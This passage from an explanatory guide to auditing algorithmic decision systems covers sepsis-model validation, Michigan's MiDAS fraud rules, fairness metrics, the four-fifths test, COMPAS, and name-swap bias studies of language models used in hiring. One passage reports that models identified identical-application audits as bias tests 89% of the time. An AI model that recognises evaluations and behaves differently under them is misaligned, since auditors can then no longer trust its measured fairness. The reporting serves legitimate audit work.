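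In 2022 Epic released a second version, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, that hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the first version on the same patients. When they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUC was still 80% to 90%. The second version improves on the first and answers the most serious criticism of it.

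False alerts remain a problem. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. The threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. The headline figures also exclude some patients. The new version is unreliable in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, which was the situation for 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan.

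Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers count the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned second version at three hospitals around Boston. Using one score per patient, they found an AUC of 86%. But that method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the entire stay for everyone else. Nurses couldn't do this because they don't know in advance who will get sepsis. When the researchers judged scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, the AUC was 62%, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. Wong and colleagues also found lower figures for individual scores, but theirs fell only to between 75% and 85% when looking 12 hours ahead. Local tuning may explain part of the difference.

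Easy cases can also make a model look better than it is. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found an AUC of 89% over all visits at Mass General Brigham, another Boston health system. In about two thirds of those visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. Among the patients it admitted to hospital, the AUC was 75%. The overall AUC ranged from 85% to 94%, depending on the definition of sepsis.

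A hospital considering the model therefore needs to test it on its own patients, at its own threshold, rather than rely on published results. It also needs to decide in advance which scores count. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. None of these validations measured whether fewer patients died.

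### When the fault is in the rules

A system without a trained model can fail just as badly. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to decide which benefit claimants had committed fraud. It compared claims with employers' wage reports. One of its rules spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they honestly reported no income.

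The process around the rules made the problem worse. MiDAS sent an automatic questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked, and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the cases decided entirely by the program and found no fraud in 93% of them. A larger review in 2017 found error rates of 85% for fully automated decisions and 44% for those partly made by staff.

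An auditor could have found the fault by following a few invented claimants through the rules by hand, or by properly investigating a random sample of decisions. At the 93% error rate, about 46 or 47 of 50 fully automated cases would have been wrong. The number of people who never replied was also a warning sign, since people cannot answer an accusation they have not seen. Tests for leakage or a bad split would have been irrelevant here.

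### Watching for decay after launch

MiDAS made automated fraud findings for almost two years, a long time to go without such a sample. Even systems that work well at launch need regular checks. Test results go out of date when the incoming data, the model or the conditions of use change, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. A recession could change who applies to the lender and who defaults, even if nobody changes the software.

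The basic method is to repeat the original measurements on a schedule. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUC every week and found no decline, although they followed it for less than six months. The lender has a harder job because its outcomes take two years to arrive. In the meantime it can track the average score, the share of applicants it flags, the share of missing inputs and early signs of trouble such as a first missed payment. These can reveal a change, but the lender needs the final outcomes to tell whether the predictions have become worse.

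Using a model can also distort the evidence about its accuracy. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis counts only patients who received both. Some alerts could therefore look correct partly because of the orders they prompted. A useful alert can also be recorded as false if early treatment prevents organ failure.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running the model silently, with no doctor seeing the scores. Wong and colleagues could not do the same, because their hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. They compared the rate of sepsis before and after the switch to the new version and found no significant change. This is somewhat reassuring, but the old version had already been sending alerts at all four health systems, so its effect on doctors' behaviour would be present in both periods.

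## Measuring differences between groups

A model can be accurate on new cases overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group of people. To find out, the auditor fills in the four-cell table separately for each group. Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south. (The default rates are unrealistically high, to keep the numbers round.)

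| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, repaid | 200 | 120 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 200 | 120 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 300 | 580 |

Several measures come out of these counts, and each answers a different question.

| Measure | Question it answers | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of all applicants does the system recommend for a loan? | 50% | 70% |
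| False positive rate | What share of the people who repaid did it wrongly flag? | 40% | 17% |
| Detection rate | What share of the people who defaulted did it flag? | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | What share of the people it flagged did default? | 60% | 60% |

The impact ratio, the north's selection rate divided by the south's, is 0.71. The system also flags good borrowers in the north more than twice as often as good borrowers in the south. Yet flagged borrowers have the same 60% risk of default in both parts of the city, so whether the model looks biased depends on which measure the auditor uses.

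Selection rates are the easiest to get because they don't require outcomes. An auditor can calculate them as soon as the system has run, and can include the people the lender turned away. But they can't show whether a gap comes from mistakes or from real differences in risk. The other three measures can help with that, but they depend on the label, so any faults in it affect them too.

Calibration within groups uses the scores instead of the flags. A score should mean the same thing for everyone, so if the model gives applicants a 30% chance of default, 30% of those in the north and 30% of those in the south should default. The health-care study's comparison of equally scored Black and White patients tested this, with illness as the outcome. Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision, because one group's flagged members may have scores further above the threshold.

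### The four-fifths test

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted a convention for judging selection rates in hiring. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

An employer that selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 38/50, or 0.76, and fails. With so few applicants the gap could easily be luck, so auditors usually add a significance test:

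z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[q(1 − q)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and q the selection rate of both groups together. Here q is 0.44, the bottom line comes to 0.070, and z is 0.12/0.070, or about 1.7. The usual cut-off is 1.96. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time.

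| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 50% and 46% | 0.92 | 5.7 |

Only the employer in the middle row clearly fails both tests. The guidelines allow for the other two cases, since a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Nobody has defined "practical" precisely enough to decide whether the gap in the bottom row counts.

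The ratio of pass rates also depends on how selective the process is. If a screening test passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which looks close to equal, even though the second group fails five times as often.

Failing doesn't by itself make a tool illegal under the guidelines, since an employer can defend it by showing that it predicts job performance. The agencies also look first at the whole hiring process, and usually don't examine each stage if the whole shows no adverse impact. A biased AI screen could therefore go unexamined if later interviews offset its bias.

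The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to AI hiring tools. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. The opinion binds the executive branch but not the courts, according to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines*, a briefing for employers.

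Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC then sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the agency voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the test, and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers that day's meeting but mentions only a different vote, which ended large companies' yearly reports on the race and sex of their workers. Anyone with the selection rates can still calculate the ratio, whatever the test's legal standing.

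### COMPAS and the arithmetic of the conflict

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's false positive rates in an investigation called "Machine Bias". It found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk more often than White ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, compared precision instead, and replied that similar shares of the Black and White defendants rated as high risk did reoffend.

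Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool cannot satisfy all the competing criteria when groups reoffend at different rates. The core of the conflict is a matter of counting. Take N people with base rate b. The number who have the outcome is bN, and the system flags a share of them equal to its detection rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. With precision at 60%, for example, that is 40/60, or two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − b)N people without the outcome gives

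false positive rate = [b/(1 − b)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × detection rate.

The lender's model has a precision and a detection rate of 0.6 in both halves of the city. The base rate is 50% in the north, so the false positive rate there has to be 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. The base rate is 30% in the south, so the false positive rate there has to be 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 17%. The difference in base rates produces this gap even if nobody treats northerners differently.

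The lender could close the gap by lowering the north's false positive rate to 17%, but if precision stayed at 60%, the model would catch only 26% of northern defaulters, compared with 60% of southern ones.

Dropping the threshold and using the scores directly doesn't avoid the problem, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves. If a group's scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people in the group who have the outcome. Write x for the average score of people without the outcome and y for the average score of people with it. Then

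(1 − b)x + by = b, or (1 − b)x = b(1 − y).

Fairness in ProPublica's sense would require x and y to be the same in both groups. In the north the equation is x = 1 − y, and in the south it is x = 0.43(1 − y). Both equations hold only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the model gives every defaulter a score of 100% and everyone else 0%.

A model can satisfy all the criteria at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. No one predicts reoffending or default perfectly, and a model can still fail the criteria when base rates are equal. An auditor should also be careful about accepting that base rates differ, because they are calculated from the label. A record of reoffending usually requires an arrest, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its recorded base rate will be higher even if people there commit no more crime.

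### Which measure should govern

The argument for comparing false positive rates across groups concerns people who would have repaid the loan or stayed out of trouble. They did nothing to justify being refused or spending a night in jail, and it seems unfair for their risk of either to depend on race or address.

Comparing false positive rates is difficult because each rate depends on who is in the group. Suppose 700 very safe borrowers move to the south and the model correctly flags none of them. The south's false positive rate falls from 17% to 9%, and the gap with the north widens, even though the lender treats every existing applicant as before.

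The lender's own cost calculation instead supports one threshold for everyone, since a default costs the same wherever the borrower lives. Equalising false positive rates would usually mean a more lenient threshold in the north, so the lender would refuse a southerner and accept a northerner with the same risk. If the groups were racial, US courts might treat that as intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion cites a case in which New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that this violated the law the department was trying to follow.

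But a single threshold can be unfair if the model predicts outcomes better for one group than another. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a system that selects people with the highest scores is likely to pass them over. For example, a hospital might have two groups of patients, with 20% of each needing extra care. The first group has detailed records, and the model gives a fifth of its patients a score of 80% and the rest 5%. The second group has almost no records, so everyone in it gets 20%. Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 50%, the hospital would give extra care to a fifth of the first group and nobody in the second.

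The choice of measure therefore depends on what a flag does to people and how far the auditor trusts the label. If a flag leads to a penalty, such as refusal or a fraud investigation, the false positive rate measures the most serious mistake. If it leads to help, the detection rate matters more, since the people harmed are those the system misses. If the label is suspect, both rates can mislead, and a gap in selection rates is a reason to go back to the design review. Whoever commissions the audit should choose the governing measure before seeing the results, because with this many measures, someone who wants a favorable result can nearly always find one. The auditor can then report the other measures alongside it, with the base rates. Amsterdam had to choose a governing measure for its welfare model.

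### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent test of a hiring algorithm's selection rates, found that averages can hide large differences. The study used records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. Applicants who scored at least 50% were recommended, and the researchers believe that employers rejected most of the others without a person looking at them.

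The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers were free to publish what they found, and the company could remove confidential information but could not block publication.

Pymetrics passed the four-fifths test when all applications were pooled. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's own researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion. But the test is meant to judge an employer's selection for a particular job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated it for each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as failing only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-score was at least 1.96.

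| Group | Overall selection rate | Average impact ratio across positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.87 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.84 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.92 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 0.96 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 29,320.

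The models did this even though the games did not use applicants' names or CVs and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

Pooling hides such gaps when they run in opposite directions. Say a warehouse job selects 70% of Black and 50% of White applicants, a finance job selects 50% of Black and 70% of White applicants, and each job has the same number of applicants from both groups. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.71, but the pooled rates are 60% and 60%. In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, describes a warehouse and finance example like this as roughly the pattern they found. Even sorting positions by occupation hid most of it. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, for Black and Asian applicants. (New York City's audit law, which a later section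 covers, lets a vendor pool data from several employers.)

The last column of the table corrects for the number of tests. If every position were fair and 5% failed by chance, 772 tests would produce about 39 false alarms. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the tests' p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal. The method compares the p-value in place k with a limit of 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests, then accepts the last result that falls below its limit and all those ranked before it. With 772 tests, the limit for the 82nd is about 0.005. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted findings should be false alarms, or about 4 of the 82.

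A regulator searching through hundreds of positions needs to correct for multiple comparisons to avoid accusing employers over differences that arose by chance, but an employer auditing one position has run only one test and has nothing to correct. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

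Missing data is a more serious weakness. Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since some affected applicants didn't report their race and some positions had too few reports to test. That seems right for the number of people affected, but the gaps between groups could be larger or smaller among people who didn't answer. About 30% of applicants gave a country other than the US, compared with 16% who gave the US, so the study applied an American test and American racial categories to many people elsewhere.

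The researchers also couldn't calculate false positive rates or precision, because they had no record of how well anyone would have done the job. So they can't tell whether the models were good at choosing employees, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They did show that the gaps existed and that an audit of the pooled data would have missed them.

### The same people rejected everywhere

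Group measures also don't show how rejections are distributed among individuals. Two vendors could each reject 40% of every group, but one might reject different people for each job while the other rejects the same people every time.

Among pymetrics applicants who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had been rejected independently at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the actual figure was higher however many positions people applied to. They made the same comparison for an earlier experiment, in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

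The likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so similar models kept scoring the same results. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the simulated applicants applied only to jobs that attracted people with overlapping applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

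### Small groups, overlapping groups and guessed groups

Testing each position separately leaves fewer people in each test, which makes gaps harder to detect. For example, if the model recommends 174 of 300 White applicants (58%) and 12 of 30 Black applicants (40%) for a position, the impact ratio is 0.69, but z is only 1.9, so the position doesn't count as showing adverse impact. It would have counted if the model had recommended one fewer Black applicant. A position that passes may still have a large gap that can't be confirmed from so few applicants, so an auditor should report the range of gaps consistent with the data along with the pass. The EEOC's guidelines suggest using results from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Adding years of data for one job seems safer than adding different jobs, if the model hasn't changed.

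People also belong to more than one group, so a model could treat women and Black applicants acceptably overall while rejecting far too many Black women. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black women in 8.5% of the positions they tested and on Black men in 9.7%, so at pymetrics the gap depended much more on race than on gender.

However, dividing applicants into finer groups makes the impact ratio harder to interpret. The average ratio was 0.84 for Black applicants, but 0.80 for Black women and 0.81 for Black men. Some of that drop is probably an artefact of comparing every group with the one selected most often. When there are more and smaller groups, one of them is more likely to have a very high selection rate by chance, which lowers the other groups' ratios. The average ratio for White applicants also fell, from 0.96 overall to 0.91 for women and 0.92 for men.

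When nobody has recorded people's race, auditors sometimes guess it from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make the gap look smaller. For example, if a system selects 58% of one group and 42% of another group of the same size, the ratio is 0.72. If the auditor misclassifies 20% of each group at random, the measured rates become 54.8% and 45.2%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, so a system that fails the four-fifths test appears to pass it.

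When the groups are the same size and the guesses about race are wrong equally often in both, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e), where e is the share of wrong guesses. An auditor can estimate e, for example by checking the guesses against people who reported their race, and then divide the measured gap by (1 − 2e) to correct it. But the errors may not be random. A method that relies on addresses will tend to misclassify Black applicants who live in mostly White areas, and if the system also scores those applicants differently from other Black applicants, the correction will be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues had no names to guess from, and used only the race applicants reported.

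## Changing one detail at a time in tests of language models

The measures in the previous section compare groups of different people, so a gap may come from the system or from real differences between the applicants. A paired test separates the two by giving the system the same application twice with one detail changed, usually the name.

Social scientists have long used the method to test human employers. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. Employers called back about 6.5% of the applicants with Black names, and the rate for those with White names was 3.2 percentage points higher (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). In the later experiment with 83,000 applications, mentioned in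 the previous section, the gap was 1.6 points.

An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. A language model normally keeps no memory between separate requests, so an auditor can pair every application with an exact copy. Gao and colleagues created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, and asked 14 models to say yes or no to a phone interview. They set the models' randomness to the minimum. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs both candidates got the same answer. The gap is therefore

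(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain this. It uses only the pairs with different answers, which should split about evenly if names don't matter. With b and c for the two counts,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here that is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would push it above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

### What a paired test can detect

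The test measures the effect of the cue, which is not quite the same as the effect of race. A name can also suggest social class or a foreign background. And if the model doesn't connect the name with any group, finding no difference is very weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and changed the names, pronouns and colleges to create eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Before relying on the models' ratings, they checked whether these changes conveyed the intended race and gender by asking the models to state both for each applicant. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched what the researchers intended.

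A paired test misses bias based on details of a person's history. For example, a model might mark down anyone with a career break, which women have more often. Both copies of an application contain the same break, so changing the name has no effect and the model passes. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the impact ratios for the real applicants hardly changed, and the models could still infer race and gender from what remained. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found persistent bias linked to candidates' education, which changing the name would not affect. Comparing selection rates does detect these effects, so an auditor needs both kinds of test.

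Adding a third copy with no name can also reveal effects that could be missed by comparing only the named copies. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored a weak résumé lower with Black, Hispanic and White names than with no name.

### Résumé studies that disagree

Studies of hiring since 2024 have reached conflicting results. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés closest to a job description. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (An and colleagues, VoxDev, 2025) describes a test in which chat models scored invented résumés with randomly assigned qualifications. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details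 about real employers to the instructions. The two newest studies, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) and *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), found that names had little effect.

| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models, 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions | White names preferred in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6% |
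| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 models, 801 real applications, ratings from 1 to 5 | Women and most non-White groups generally rated moderately higher |
| An and colleagues | 5 models, about 361,000 résumés, scores from 0 to 100 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with White men: Black women +0.38, White women +0.22, Black men −0.30 |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models, yes or no to an interview | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, once prompts were realistic |
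| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 24,024 pairs each, yes or no to a phone interview | 2.1 points in favour of White names in the 2023 model; no clear gap, or 0.4 to 3.0 points in favour of Black names, in later ones |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models, 40,726 requests on hiring, lending and medical triage | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction |
| Roy and colleagues | 4 models, 14 jobs in India, scores from 0 to 100 | No overall effect of caste surnames; US names mattered in one model |

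Wilson and Caliskan's result depends on how they chose the names. To reflect the US population, they used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The original result is closer to what real applicants would experience, but the second suggests that much of the gap came from how often a name appeared in the models' training data.

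The small gaps in An and colleagues' study, measured on a 100-point scale, matter near a threshold. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would lower a Black man's chance of passing by 1.4 percentage points.

Roy and colleagues built a bank of 210 résumés by adding and removing qualifications. They first tested Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes, then names associated with five ethnic groups in the US. In the second test, they found 29 significant differences in Nemotron-3-Ultra and none in MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. For example, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

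Some individual scores still differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers found such cases by searching the results afterwards, and some favoured the other caste group, so these cases are weak evidence of caste bias. Random variation between runs might also explain the difference. Whatever the cause, a threshold of 70 would have rejected the résumé under the first name and passed it under the second.

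### Newer models and more realistic prompts

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that models have changed since 2023. In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training now favour women and non-White candidates. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

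The models' age can't be the whole explanation, because studies of the same models also disagree. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men and White candidates, while Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé studies of a single version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none. *FAIRE* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was biased against Black résumés, but Karvonen and Marks found that it favoured Black candidates.

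The prompt seems to matter at least as much. Karvonen and Marks began with simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added the name, location and published culture of a real company, such as Meta. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap remained after the researchers deleted the company's language about diversity, so that language wasn't the cause.

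Not every change of context has such an effect. Gaebler and colleagues replaced the diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and GPT-3.5's ratings showed a similar pattern.

These results suggest a limit to one of the newest studies. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts that didn't name an employer, so they may have tested their five models under the conditions where bias is least likely to appear. Their result doesn't show that a screening product with a page of company-specific instructions is free of bias. An auditor should test the product with the employer's actual prompt, including any instruction about how selective to be.

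### Scores, rankings and the order of candidates

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question could explain the conflict. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in hiring, lending and triage, and didn't find this reversal. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point hiring scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

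The researchers planted artificial gaps in the data to test what size of gap their rankings could detect. They recovered a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the method can't reliably detect gaps that small. After collecting more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black names, which is below the largest penalty in the charity study, 0.067 positions. They couldn't rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

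The form of the answer also determines how much detail a test can pick up. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for each of 14 jobs and counted how often each model's judgment became less favourable.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Score from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
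| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

A yes-or-no answer that seldom changes when a candidate loses three required qualifications is unlikely to reveal a small effect of a name. MiniMax-M3's average score for one software engineer fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted that candidate every time. An auditor should therefore use fine-grained scores to look for bias, and also test the answer format the employer uses to see whether any bias changes decisions.

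When a model ranks candidates, the order in which they are listed also affects the result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, although we can't tell from the data which effect was really larger. Roy and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. All four models they tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first.

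If an auditor always listed the White name first, the effect of list order would look like racial bias. Putting each name in each position equally often prevents this. Roy and colleagues tested all 24 orders of four résumés.

Ties can also mislead. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four copies of an application under names from four racial groups and allowed equal ranks. The models tied the candidates every time, but they also tied every set in which the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties may just mean that the models recognised identical qualifications.

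The models may also have recognised the test. When asked what the request was for, they described the identical applications as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers then disguised the comparison by giving the candidates different qualifications and rotating the names across many sets. The models described these as a bias test only 2% of the time, and never tied all the candidates. (A multiple-choice version of the question put the figure at 70%, but also at 74% for sets with no racial contrast, so offering the answer seems to have prompted it.)

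### Removing race and gender inside the model

An auditor with access to a language model's internals can change those instead of the application. At each layer, the model represents every word or piece of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept.

Karvonen and Marks looked for such directions using a separate set of invented scenarios. At each layer they averaged the activations for texts about White people, did the same for texts about Black people, and took the difference, adjusted for how much each number normally varies. They repeated this for gender. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a real résumé, they replaced each activation v with

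v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction. If White texts average 3 and Black texts average 1, for example, b is 2, and the edit moves every application to 2. Everything at right angles to u stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the cue was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network instead of a name. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, though this is weak evidence of whether the models still recognised good candidates.

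Since the résumé and instructions stay the same, a smaller gap after removing the directions is evidence that information along them was affecting decisions. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an auditor who read only that reasoning would have missed this. The directions may also carry related information, such as social class. Removing random directions of the same size would help show whether the effect is specific to race and gender.

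The edit also may not remove all of race's influence, because a model could encode race in other ways or penalise a career history that differs between groups. And a fair result from the edited model doesn't show whether the unedited model that an employer is using is fair. The method requires access to the activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models, not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

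### Paired prompts for political slant

AI companies use a similar method to test whether their models treat political views evenly. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for an argument that the Democratic approach to health care is better and the same request for the Republican approach. The two answers have to differ, so the auditor can't compare them directly like résumé scores. Anthropic instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether both were equally thorough and well argued. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

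OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. Answers to emotionally charged liberal prompts were less neutral than answers to charged conservative ones.

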